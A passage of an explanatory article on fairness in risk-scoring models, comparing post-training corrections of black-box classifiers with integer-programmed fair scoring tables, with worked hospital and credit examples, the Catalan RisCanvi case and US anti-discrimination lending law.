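| None | 80% | 20% | 30 |
| Equalized odds within 5 points | 65% | 16% | 38 |
| Exact equal opportunity | 60% | 15% | 41 |
| Exact equalized odds | 60% | 20% | 45 |

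Random decisions are hard to defend to the people they affect. Two patients with identical records can get different decisions, and if one asks why the hospital withdrew a flag, the only explanation is chance.

### Separate cut-offs for a score

Most models calculate a score before they give a yes or no. If the hospital can see the score, it can withdraw flags from the patients with the lowest scores instead of picking patients at random. Each cut-off gives a group one pair of false and true positive rates, and the pairs for all cut-offs trace the group's ROC curve.

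Equal opportunity can be met without randomness if the score is fine-grained enough. The hospital picks a true positive rate and finds the cut-off that produces it in each group. Equalized odds is harder, because the groups must also have the same false positive rate. Two fixed cut-offs can achieve this only where the groups' ROC curves meet, and the error rates there may be poor.

Otherwise, the hospital uses two cut-offs within a group. It flags everyone above the upper cut-off and nobody below the lower one, and decides at random for people in between. At each false positive rate, the corrected model can only reach the true positive rate of the group for which the score works worst.

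Hardt and colleagues tried this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute. They imagined a lender who profits from customers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. For this lender, accepting someone who defaults is about 4.6 times as costly as refusing someone who would not default.

| Rule | Cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One for each group | 100% |
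| Race-blind | The same for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One for each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two for each group, with chance in between | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | One for each group | 69.8% |

Among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify under the race-blind rule than white or Asian people. Equalized odds lost more than twice as much profit as equal opportunity because the score predicted default best for white people, and equalized odds could not use that extra accuracy.

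Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this loss because it moves the burden of poor predictions from the applicants to the lender, who can pay for better data. This argument is reasonable for the lender, although they concede that equalized odds also made loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers of every race. It is much weaker for the hospital, where most of the harm falls on the 15 additional patients in group A whom the corrected model misses.

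They also proved that if the score is the best possible estimate of risk from the features and the group, correcting it produces a rule at least as accurate as any other that satisfies equalized odds. Real scores fall short of this, and *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows that correcting a weaker model can be far from optimal.

*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) describes a method for statistical parity in which a single number determines every group's cut-off. When the user changes the fairness tolerance, a quick search finds the new number, and the model needs no retraining.

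A correction based only on scores, groups and outcomes cannot account for why the groups' scores differ. Hardt and colleagues showed this with two constructed situations. In one, the best score combines a relevant record, such as a person's driving history, with a stand-in for their group, such as the language they speak at home. In the other, the best score is wealth, which directly affects repayment and differs between groups. The first looks like profiling and the second may not, but scores, groups and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both, so any such correction must treat them alike. Someone reading a table of points could at least see whether it used language or wealth.

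### Moving scores with an integer program

Equal precision is no easier to write as a linear constraint after training than during it. Hsu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) handle it in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* with a mixed integer program that adjusts the model's scores without changing the model.

1. **Sort the scores into bands.** The user chooses how many, say ten.
2. **Give each group a table of moves.** The table contains the probability of moving from each old band to each new one. For example, it might leave someone in band 6 there with probability 0.8 and move them to band 7 with probability 0.2.
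3. **Compare the groups in every new band.** For statistical parity, each band must contain a similar share of each group. For equalized odds, this must hold separately for people with and without the outcome. For equal precision, a similar share of each group's members in the band must have the outcome.
4. **Move the scores as little as possible.** The objective is the average distance moved. Other constraints rule out long jumps and ensure that people in higher bands still have the outcome at least as often as people in lower ones.

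The first two criteria are linear in the probabilities, but equal precision involves the product of two variables, the share of a band's members who have the outcome and the number of people in the band. The program represents the share in binary, so 0.625 becomes 1/2 + 1/8, with a yes-or-no variable for each digit. The product of a yes-or-no variable and a bounded quantity can be written as linear constraints, much like a big-M constraint. Fourteen digits are enough to represent the share to within 0.0001.

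With ten bands and two groups, the program has 200 probabilities to choose, however many people the data cover, whereas SLIM needs a yes-or-no variable for each person. The program is still hard to solve. After ten minutes per run on eight data sets, Gurobi's average optimality gaps ranged from 1.7% to 17.1%, with the largest on COMPAS. A general-purpose solver without whole-number variables did worse. On COMPAS, its adjusted scores had an AUC of 0.51, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.74 for the integer program.

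Anyone implementing the method should check the constraint on moves between bands. In the explanation, the probabilities of moving out of each band must add up to 1, but the printed formula adds up the probabilities of moving into each band.

Hsu and colleagues argue that the result is easy to interpret because people can look up their band and see where their score might move. The correction is readable, but the original score is as opaque as before, and the move is still a random draw. In one test on new people, the method roughly halved the largest gaps in statistical parity and equalized odds, but the largest gap in precision, the criterion that required the integer variables, rose from 14.7 to 15.5 points.

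*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) describes a later method that avoids integer variables. The method first chooses target false and true positive rates for each group, within the region that the group's ROC curve allows. To keep the constraint on precision linear, it holds every group's precision within a fixed range. It solves a linear program for each of many ranges and selects the best result.

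They then adjust the decisions to meet those targets. One of their two procedures mixes the model's decisions with random ones. The hospital's correction can also be described this way, as replacing a third of group A's predictions with random ones that flag one patient in five.

On census income data with five groups, researchers set a limit of 5 points on the gaps between groups in the share flagged, both error rates and precision. Accuracy fell from 79% to 69%. The first three gaps averaged 5 points or less. The precision gap averaged 7, which the researchers count as a success because it is within two standard deviations of the limit. They did not limit the gap in how often people the model did not flag turned out to have the outcome, and it grew from 8 to 23 points.

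Jiang and Dobriban also report that the correction changed only about 3% of decisions. They count the random changes made after the new cut-offs are in place, but not the decisions changed by the new cut-offs themselves. The total share of the original model's decisions that changed must be higher, because accuracy can fall by ten points only if at least 10% of decisions change.

Jiang and Dobriban also tested the integer program of Hsu and colleagues. On COMPAS, it reduced the gap between groups in the share flagged only from 28 to 26 percentage points. Jiang and Dobriban attribute this to the program in effect fixing each group's cut-off at the group's median score, which can prevent it from reaching the best rates.

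Integer programming can also correct the internal structure of a trained model if its owner allows access. Vidal and Ferry describe FADE, which edits a biased decision tree to meet a fairness limit while keeping its predictions or structure as close as possible to the original.

### Calibration allows only one correction

Doctors and judges often use a probability directly, so they need it to be calibrated in each group. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that calibration and equalized odds conflict when base rates differ. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that in that case a calibrated model can equalize only one error measure across groups, unless its predictions are perfect.

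Suppose half of group 1 and a fifth of group 2 are in danger, and calibrated scores have these averages.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of endangered patients | 70% | 60% |
| Average score of safe patients | 30% | 10% |

The hospital wants endangered patients to have the same average score in both groups. If it cannot improve group 2's scores, it has to lower group 1's average to 60%. The method picks half of group 1's patients at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate, 50%. The new average is halfway between 70% and 50%. The scores stay calibrated because half of the patients given 50% are in danger.

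But the average score of safe patients in group 1 has now risen from 30% to 40%, so the gap between the groups' safe patients grows from 20 to 30 points. Equalising the safe patients' scores instead is impossible, because the average for safe patients in group 2 would have to rise from 10% to 30%. Even replacing every score in that group with the group's base rate would raise it only to 20%.

Both problems occurred in real data. On income data with gender as the sensitive attribute, equalising one error measure widened the gap in the other. On COMPAS, no amount of withheld information could equalise the false positive measure. The method worked well only on heart disease data, where the two age groups already had similar weighted errors.

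Pleiss and colleagues object to their own solution because it only makes predictions worse for one group, and does so for people picked at random. Another method might spread the harm more evenly, but they proved that none can make fewer errors while keeping the scores calibrated. They suggest choosing either calibration or equal error rates, and improving predictions for the worse-served group where possible. The AIF360 toolkit includes the method, though *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on such tools, lists it as having no fairness guarantee.

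Separate cut-offs avoid part of this conflict because they leave the scores unchanged, so a doctor can still read a score of 30% as a 30% risk. The conflict remains for the flags, which then correspond to different levels of risk in different groups.

### When group membership is unknown

The methods by Hardt and colleagues and Pleiss and colleagues require knowing a new patient's group, but a hospital may not have this information or may not be allowed to use it. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) calls this requirement a serious practical limit.

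Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, replace group membership with a prediction of it. Suppose statistical parity calls for a cut-off of 40% in group 1 and 60% in group 2. If a patient's features suggest a 75% chance of belonging to group 1, the patient's own cut-off is

0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 60% = 45%.

For equalized odds, the method needs the probability of each combination of group and outcome, such as the probability that a patient is in group 1 and in danger. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) uses the same idea for several sensitive attributes at once.

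To train the group predictor, developers still need a sample of people whose groups are known. The predictor's probabilities must also be right on average, including among people with similar risk scores, or the groups can still end up with different rates. Even when the probabilities are right, the correction helps or harms people according to which group they resemble. For example, a member of group 2 whose record looks typical of group 1 gets a cut-off close to group 1's.

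Xian and Zhao add a tiny random amount to each score to break ties. They acknowledge that this can give people with identical features different answers, which may seem unfair. Developers can avoid this by leaving out the random amount and accepting a small gap between groups.

*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) describes a simpler method that runs the model twice for each person, once with each value of the sensitive attribute, and averages the two results. If a model gives someone a 60% risk as a man and 40% as a woman, the corrected risk is 50%, and the method doesn't need to know the person's actual sex. Averaging removes the direct effect of the attribute but leaves the effect of its proxies. If the model never used sex as an input, both runs give the same result and the method changes nothing.

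### Corrections in a college

McConvey and colleagues tested six corrections on 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario. They trained their own model to stand in for a vendor's and treated it as a black box. The corrections moved errors from one group to another but did not consistently reduce the gaps between groups.

Implementation details mattered a great deal. Some corrections favour whichever group is disadvantaged, so the software needs a way to identify that group. Two of the six identified it by size and ended up helping groups that were already better off. Small groups remained poorly served. The category for unknown gender, which also included non-binary students, had only 154 students, too few to set a reliable cut-off.

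Another correction sets cut-offs so that the model predicts success for half of every group. The other half would then be flagged as at risk, but the college's advisers could handle only about 8% to 25% of students. A correction must therefore limit the total number of students flagged as well as the gap between groups.

A seventh method, xOrder, was ruled out before the test began. It works for only two groups, so it could not be used for age or gender in these data. McConvey and colleagues estimated that xOrder would take months to run on the remaining comparison, between domestic and international students.

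### Two cut-offs on one scoring table

All these corrections need only a model's output, so they work on scoring rules too. Suppose a short scoring table gives each patient a total from 0 to 4, and a sample contains 100 endangered and 100 safe patients from each group.

| Flag totals of at least | Group 1, true positive rate | Group 1, false positive rate | Group 2, true positive rate | Group 2, false positive rate |
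|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 5% | 20% | 3% |
| 3 | 60% | 15% | 40% | 8% |
| 2 | 80% | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| 1 | 95% | 60% | 80% | 45% |

The original rule flags totals of 2 or more in both groups, and its true positive rates differ by 20 percentage points. The hospital can close this gap by raising the cut-off for group 1 or lowering it for group 2.

| Cut-offs for groups 1 and 2 | True positive rates | False positive rates | Patients missed | False alarms |
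|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 80% and 60% | 30% and 20% | 60 | 50 |
| 3 and 2 | 60% and 60% | 15% and 20% | 80 | 35 |
| 2 and 1 | 80% and 80% | 30% and 45% | 40 | 75 |

Both corrections satisfy equal opportunity and make 115 errors. The first also meets equalized odds at a tolerance of 5 points, but it misses 20 more patients than the original rule. The second misses 20 fewer but raises 25 more false alarms. If a missed patient is worse than a false alarm, the hospital should prefer the second, which achieves equal opportunity without withdrawing anyone's treatment.

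Each group has six possible cut-offs, including those that flag everyone or nobody, so the hospital can compare all 36 pairs without a solver. It should then check the chosen pair on people outside the sample. However, because totals are whole numbers, each step in a cut-off changes whether many people are flagged. Lowering group 2's cut-off from 2 to 1 raises its false positive rate by 25 percentage points. If no pair comes close enough to equality, the hospital can flag a random share of patients with one particular total and print the probability beside the table.

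Using a separate cut-off for each group is equivalent to adding a row to the scoring table. For example, flagging totals of at least 3 in group 1 and at least 2 in group 2 gives the same decisions as adding 1 point for membership of group 2 and flagging everyone with at least 3. An integer program that may use the sensitive attribute could include this row and adjust the other points at the same time. If its row limit leaves room for the extra row and the tolerance is the same, its optimal table can't make more errors on the training data than the corrected rule. If the program may not use the attribute, separate cut-offs, where the law allows them, can produce decisions that are impossible with any table available to the program.

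## Does a fair scoring rule do as well as a corrected black box?

A fair scoring rule loses some accuracy because it must fit into a short table. A corrected black box can use every pattern in the data, but the correction overrides some of its decisions. Theoretical results give conditions under which correcting a finished model loses little accuracy, and experiments roughly show how often real data meet them.

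### When does correcting a finished model work?

The optimality proof by Hardt and colleagues applies only to scores that are the best possible estimate of risk. Woodworth and colleagues constructed an example in which correcting a less informative prediction fails badly. In a hospital version of this example, 100 patients are in danger and 100 are safe. Group membership alone classifies 90% of the patients correctly, and a medical test classifies 80% correctly.

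| | In danger | Safe | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, positive test | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Group 1, negative test | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Group 2, positive test | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Group 2, negative test | 2 | 72 | 3% |

The most accurate yes-or-no rule flags everyone with a risk above 50%, which means all of group 1 and nobody in group 2. It makes 20 errors and doesn't use the test. A correction based on the rule's outputs and the groups can't distinguish between patients in the same group, so it can only flag a random share of each group. Equalized odds requires the same share in both groups, and any such share gives an expected 100 errors among the hospital's 200 patients. Following the test alone would also satisfy equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in each group, but would make only 40 errors.

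The hospital can avoid this problem by correcting the risks in the last column instead of the yes-or-no answers. With a cut-off of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 2, it flags exactly the patients with a positive test. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) therefore treats the positive results on correcting scores and the negative results on correcting yes-or-no answers as complementary. A black box that outputs only yes-or-no answers can be a poor candidate for correction, even if those answers are as accurate as possible.

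Short scoring tables can have this weakness even when their totals are available. Woodworth and colleagues proved a version of the result for linear models with few features. If the hospital's table has room for only one row, the most predictive choice is group membership. Everyone in a group then has the same total, so separate cut-offs for each group can't help. An integer program with an equalized odds constraint would choose the test instead. Barring the sensitive attribute from the table avoids the problem in this example, but a close proxy, such as a neighbourhood where nearly everyone belongs to one group, could cause it again.

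The example is extreme because 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 are in danger. Still, it suggests imposing fairness on a short table while fitting it, and correcting a black box after it has been fitted if its scores are accurate and available.

A rule that meets the fairness constraint in training may not meet it for new people, so Woodworth and colleagues recommend fitting a rule with the constraint on half of the data and then correcting it on the other half. For two groups, the correction sets only four probabilities, so the number of possible rules no longer affects how small a gap they can guarantee. If the fitted rule's true and false positive rates each differ by at most 5 points between the groups, removing the gaps completely raises the error rate by at most 5 points.

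The accuracy lost by correcting a model after training, rather than constraining it during training, also depends on the fairness criterion. Woodworth and colleagues define a weaker version of equalized odds, which requires only that the score and the group be no more correlated than their separate correlations with the outcome would explain. For linear models that minimise squared error, correcting the best unconstrained model gives the best model that meets this criterion. However, the corrected weights are generally fractions, so they don't form a table of whole-number points.

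### A test with 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether post-processing falls short on real data. They used five data sets from the 2018 US census survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people each, and a separate health care survey. Their fairness criterion was equalized odds, and the main tests compared four racial groups.

The study trained boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regressions, alone and combined with five fairness methods that change the data or the training. This gave 20 procedures. Training 50 versions of each in 11 test scenarios produced 11,000 models.

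Earlier comparisons often put post-processing at a disadvantage. They required corrected models to equalise error rates exactly while allowing other methods some slack, and they compared methods whose underlying models differed in quality. Cruz and Hardt solved the first problem with a linear program that corrects a model to within any chosen tolerance. They invented a procedure called unprocessing to address the second.

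Suppose a model trained to be fair is 77% accurate with a gap of 4 points, and an ordinary model is 80% accurate with a gap of 15 points. Neither is better on both counts. Unprocessing gives the fair model a separate cut-off for each group, chosen to maximise accuracy regardless of fairness. If this raises its accuracy to only 79%, its scores are probably less informative than the ordinary model's. Correcting the ordinary model to a gap of 4 points should then give an accuracy of at least 77%.

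On each census data set, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the most accurate one and corrected it at tolerances one percentage point apart. On new people, the corrected model matched or beat all 1,000 original models at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The result was the same when they compared only Black and white people, although the gaps were smaller to begin with. On the income data, the most accurate model had a gap of 16 points between these two groups, compared with 38 points among all four groups.

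Fairness methods can still be useful during training. The model that Cruz and Hardt picked always used boosted trees, but on three of the five census data sets it also used a fairness method. They suggest that extra computation may be one reason such models sometimes predict better. One in-processing method took about ten times as long to fit as ordinary boosted trees.

Cruz and Hardt did not test any scoring rules. The most similar models in their study were logistic regressions, and on the income and health coverage data, none of these came close to the best combinations of accuracy and fairness, with or without a fairness method. A scoring table can do better than a plain logistic regression if its rows divide age or working hours into useful bands, but boosted trees can also find patterns that involve many features at once.

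The size of the data also favoured the black boxes. The smallest data set had 49,000 people, while developers fitted the fair scoring rules described earlier to data sets of between about 500 and 10,000. In data sets as small as these, boosted trees have less chance to learn complicated patterns, and their scores are likely to be further from the best possible estimate of risk. This weakens the theoretical case for correcting them.

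Later work has not settled the matter. A 2026 review, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, still holds that in-processing typically gives the best trade-off, as Rouzot and colleagues did in 2023. The review's reason is that in-processing optimises accuracy and fairness together, but Cruz and Hardt's correction does too, since it looks for the most accurate cut-offs within a fairness tolerance. Unlike that correction, in-processing can change the scores themselves, which matters only if better fair scores exist.

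*Bias Begins with Data* (2025) describes a benchmark with a much wider range of data. It runs seven fairness methods and a baseline five times on each of 136 combinations of data set and sensitive attribute, or 5,440 runs in total. But its post-processing method corrects a logistic regression, so the benchmark can't show how a corrected black box would compare.

*OxonFair* (2024), which presents a fairness toolkit, argues for imposing fairness on held-out data rather than training data. A flexible model may classify almost everyone in its training data correctly, so its error rates there are close to zero in every group and limiting the gap between groups has hardly any effect. The paper cites a benchmark on medical images in which the leading in-processing methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training. A short scoring table can't fit its training data this closely, so the objection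 is much weaker for scoring rules.

### Predicting reoffending in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate who will reoffend. It is a logistic regression with 43 features. Twenty are fixed, such as the age when someone began committing crimes, and 23 can change, such as education. RisCanvi assigns each prisoner a low, medium or high risk level, which staff consider in their reports on parole and prison conditions. In 2024, an external audit found that it missed many reoffenders and that its false positive rates differed between Spanish nationals and foreigners. The auditors recommended replacing it with CatBoost, a black-box model that combines many decision trees.

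Singh and Castillo compared both models with SLIM and FairSLIM, using their data on 17,542 releases. They trained CatBoost on the same releases as the scoring rules and tested all the models on the 1,881 releases from 2019. They constrained CatBoost, like the scoring rules, so that a worse value of a feature could never lower the predicted risk. The last two columns show the largest gaps between groups, in percentage points.

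| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| CatBoost | 63.6% | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% | 11.4 | 5.4 |
| SLIM | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| FairSLIM, lowest risk | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% | 0.5 | 5.9 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders whom the model flags and the share of other people whom it does not. It is more informative than accuracy here, because a rule that flagged nobody would be 71% accurate but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. RisCanvi's balanced accuracy is only slightly above 50%, because it misses 84% of reoffenders. This is weak evidence against logistic regression in general, since RisCanvi's developers had about a seventeenth as much data as Singh and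 Castillo.

CatBoost's balanced accuracy was 2.3 points higher than SLIM's on the training data but only 0.7 points higher on the 2019 releases. With 1,881 people, each figure has a standard error of about 1 point, so we can't tell from this test which of the three new models predicts best. The results do suggest that the black box has no large advantage on these data, and Singh and Castillo reasonably conclude that their results undermine the case for replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost.

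The fairness comparison is less conclusive because Singh and Castillo did not correct CatBoost. Separate cut-offs for each group might have closed much of its 11.4-point gap in false positive rates. CatBoost's cut-off also partly explains its low accuracy. Reoffending was much rarer in the test data than in the training data, so both CatBoost and SLIM flagged too many people. FairSLIM was more accurate and flagged far fewer people, and a higher cut-off would probably have made CatBoost more accurate too.

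The last row of the table shows a policy of taking each person's lowest score from 78 FairSLIM tables, so it is also not a single scoring rule. Singh and Castillo also tried combining the tables' predictions, picking a table at random for each person, and using the highest score, but taking the lowest score gave the best balanced accuracy. It also did better than the fairest single table, by an amount they show only in a chart. To confirm a flag by hand, a prisoner would have to work through all 78 tables, which may be long because the integer program, as printed, does not limit the number of rows.

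FairSLIM also had little unfairness to remove in this test. Plain SLIM's false positive gap was already only 2.5 points, and its false negative gap was the same as the lowest-risk policy's. The policy's false positive gap was 0.5 points, but the test included so few women that a gap this small must be partly due to chance.

### The nearest direct tests

No published study appears to have compared an integer-programmed fair scoring rule with a black box corrected after training, on the same data. Two tests of other readable models make a similar comparison.

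Jo and colleagues compared their fair decision trees with six other kinds of model on the COMPAS data, census income data and German credit data. To make the other models fair, they used one pre-processing method, one in-processing method and one post-processing method. The trees have at most three levels of questions. A tree with two levels has 7 nodes, while the random forest for COMPAS had 59,126.

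The 4.2-point lead of the best complex models over the trees effectively leaves out post-processing. The correction by Hardt and colleagues produced gaps of about 60 to 90 points, so Jo and colleagues omitted it from their charts. Gaps that large suggest a problem with how the method was set up, since it is designed to equalise error rates. Jo and colleagues also ran it without a tolerance, so it gave only one result per model, whereas Cruz and Hardt's version could have given a trade-off curve.

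The trees were also at a disadvantage. The solver did not finish the three-level trees within three hours, and on the income data the trees learned from 2,700 people while the other methods learned from about 22,600. On the COMPAS data, a neural network with pre-processing was about 3 points more accurate than a two-level tree where both had results. But the network had no results with a gap below 15 points, so its lead would be irrelevant if a court required a gap of 5 points or less.

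Lawless and colleagues compared their fair rule sets with a logistic regression corrected with separate cut-offs. The rule sets predicted better on the COMPAS and credit default data, but the corrected regression predicted better on the income data. A readable model with built-in fairness can therefore beat a corrected model, at least when the corrected model is a simple one like logistic regression, which is an easier test than boosted trees would have been.

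### Practical differences

If the two approaches are about equally accurate, the choice may depend on practical differences. A finished scoring table can leave out group membership, whereas most corrections need to know each new person's group. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) describes a correction that works on any model and doesn't need this information, but notes that most existing methods don't do both.

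Corrections that rely on chance usually give everyone between two cut-offs the same probability of a positive decision. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) criticises this method because it discards any information in the differences between those people's scores, and because two people with nearly equal scores can have very different chances if a cut-off falls between them. A scoring rule also has a sharp cut-off, but people with the same total always get the same decision. Accepting a small gap can make chance unnecessary, as in one example by Cruz and Hardt where a tolerance of 5 points was enough.

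Building a fair scoring rule can take much more computation than correcting a black box. Singh and Castillo's pool of 78 tables took up to 60 hours of solver time. Woodworth and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption, finding a nearly fair classifier that is almost as good as the best fair linear one takes exponential time in the worst case. A simple correction needs only a small linear program, and even the integer program by Hsu and colleagues does not grow with the number of people. The black box must still be trained, but boosted trees are usually quick to fit.

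The solver's extra work can still be useful. Vidal and Ferry point out that developers can measure faster methods against an optimum or a bound from a smaller problem.

Corrections are also easier to update. Woodworth and colleagues note that developers can repeat a correction as new outcomes arrive, without retraining the model. They need only the predictions, groups and outcomes. Updating a scoring rule usually means solving the integer program again, which may change the points as well as the cut-off. But if a supplier updates a black box, the old cut-offs may no longer equalise error rates, and the buyer has to collect new outcomes before resetting the cut-offs.

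A scoring table is easier to check than a black box only if people can see it, so keeping it secret removes much of its advantage. Singh and Castillo observe that prisoners and the staff who assess them usually cannot see the rule behind a risk score.

| | Fair scoring rule | Corrected black box |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Similar to an uncorrected black box in Catalonia, but little other direct evidence | Matched or beat other fairness methods on large census data |
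| Guarantee | Meets the tolerance on the training data, and the solver can prove or bound how close the table is to the best | Meets the tolerance on the correction sample, and is close to the best possible rule only if the scores are close to the best estimate of risk |
| Group data at decision time | Not needed | Usually needed |
| Randomness | None | Often needed for exact equalized odds, but a tolerance can avoid it |
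| Computing cost | From minutes to many hours, often without a proof | Ordinary training plus a correction that is usually quick |
| Updating | Solve the program again | Reset the cut-offs using new outcomes |
| Checking | Anyone with the table can recalculate a decision | The cut-offs are readable, but the score is not |

A parole board is a good candidate for a fair scoring rule. Prisoners need to be able to challenge a score, the decision should not depend on chance, and the Catalan results suggest that a black box would predict little better. A clinic with a few thousand patient records and no computer at the bedside is another. In both cases the developers need the training data and enough time to run the solver.

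A lender with millions of past loans has more reason to correct a black box, if it is allowed to use each applicant's group. The black box's scores are likely to be accurate, even one percentage point of accuracy affects thousands of applicants, and the lender can reset the cut-offs as repayments come in. A college that buys a prediction system may have no option but to correct its predictions, because it can't retrain the model. It should at least ask the supplier for the scores, since a correction based only on yes-or-no answers can be much less accurate.

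When both approaches are possible, developers can fit a black box only as a benchmark for the table's accuracy. They should correct the black box to the same fairness tolerance as the table and test both on the same held-out people. If the difference is within the margin of error, they can use the table without any known loss of accuracy.

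## What does the law allow and require?

A lender can use separate cut-offs for each group to correct a black-box model only if the law lets it treat applicants differently on that basis. American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone when that rule harms one group more than others and has no adequate justification. A scoring table that adds 2 points towards default for being a woman is disparate treatment, even if men and women end up with the same approval rate. There can still be a disparate impact if the table leaves out sex.

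### Using group membership

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) explains that directly considering such a characteristic when evaluating an application is typically disparate treatment. A scoring rule with a row for sex or a separate cut-off for women directly considers sex. Age is a partial exception, because a statistically sound scoring system may use it provided that an elderly applicant's age does not count against them.

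Hiring law is more explicit. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Criminal courts have more latitude. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a due process objection to COMPAS's use of gender, reasoning that it made the predictions more accurate. The court did not consider separate cut-offs meant to equalise error rates.

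Corrections that estimate a person's group from other features may still be disparate treatment. Even supporters of the CFPB's rule told the agency that intentionally using a proxy for a protected characteristic is disparate treatment. Basing a cut-off on the estimated chance that an applicant is a woman looks much like using such a proxy.

An integer program can use group membership in training and leave it out of the finished table. No court appears to have decided whether this is disparate treatment. The main argument against calling it disparate treatment is that applicants with the same features get the same total, whatever their group. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) also gives that position some support. The Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results, but it added that employers may consider, before giving a test,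 how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Fitting a table before anyone applies resembles this kind of test design.

The CFPB, however, worries that lenders consider protected characteristics when they develop policies, as they do when they use a fairness constraint. It regards this as contrary to the Act's purposes. A challenger might object, for example, to the made-up lender's table, which subtracts a point for living in a city only to narrow the gap between groups. A lender would find it easier to defend a program that chooses among almost equally accurate tables in which every row helps to predict default.

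### When is an unequal effect unlawful?

The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in employment in 1971 and in housing, including mortgages, in 2015. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, describe the usual three steps:

1. The person challenging a policy shows that it creates a disparity.
2. The defendant shows that the policy serves a legitimate goal, which lawyers call business necessity.
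3. The challenger can still win by showing that another policy would serve the goal with a less discriminatory effect.

In employment, the four-fifths guideline of 1978 helps with the first step, but meeting it does not guarantee legal safety. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and selects 50% of one and 41% of the other. The ratio is 82%, which meets the guideline, yet chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 times. The guideline allows agencies to treat such a gap as evidence of adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. If the employer instead selects 10 of 20 people from one group and 7 of 20 from the other, the ratio is 70%, which falls short of the guideline but could easily be due to chance. Enforcing the 80% ratio, whether in an integer program or by correcting a black-box model, therefore settles only part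 of the legal question.

Federal policy now opposes disparate-impact claims. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a statute. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact claims. The rule took effect on 21 July. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement.

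The CFPB mainly argues that the Act lacks wording about effects, such as the Fair Housing Act's ban on practices that "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question, but by the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act and two have assumed that they are possible.

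Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. The National Consumer Law Center's (NCLC) *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes one in the District of Columbia. Rouzer (2026) announced the other, in Massachusetts, on 29 October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. NCLC represents the plaintiffs in the Massachusetts case. No ruling in either case appears to have been published by early December 2026.

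Lenders still have reasons to measure gaps. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns them not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, because liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. A mortgage lender therefore faces federal disparate-impact claims whatever happens to Regulation B, while a credit card issuer's liability may depend on the state. In both cases, separate cut-offs for different groups could replace a disparate-impact problem with a disparate-treatment one.

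### Finding a less discriminatory alternative

The third step is to determine whether a fairer policy exists, which an integer program can do. Gillis and colleagues start with a lender's existing model and a sample of people whose groups and outcomes are known. Their program searches for the linear classifier with the smallest gap between groups in wrongful refusals. The new classifier must not refuse a larger share of good borrowers, or approve a larger share of defaulters, than the existing model does.

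They limit both error rates because equally accurate models can differ in profit. If a $1,000 loan earns $250 in interest, a lender forgoes $250 by refusing a good borrower but loses $1,000 by approving one who defaults. Langlade and colleagues' program for finding the range of gaps limits only total errors, so it could return an alternative that a lender would rightly reject.

The program needs only two figures about the existing model, its error rates on the sample. A challenger can therefore test a black box without seeing inside it. There are three possible results:

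- **Discovery.** The solver finds a classifier that meets both limits and has a smaller gap.
- **Refutation.** The solver proves that no such classifier exists, or that the best one hardly reduces the gap.
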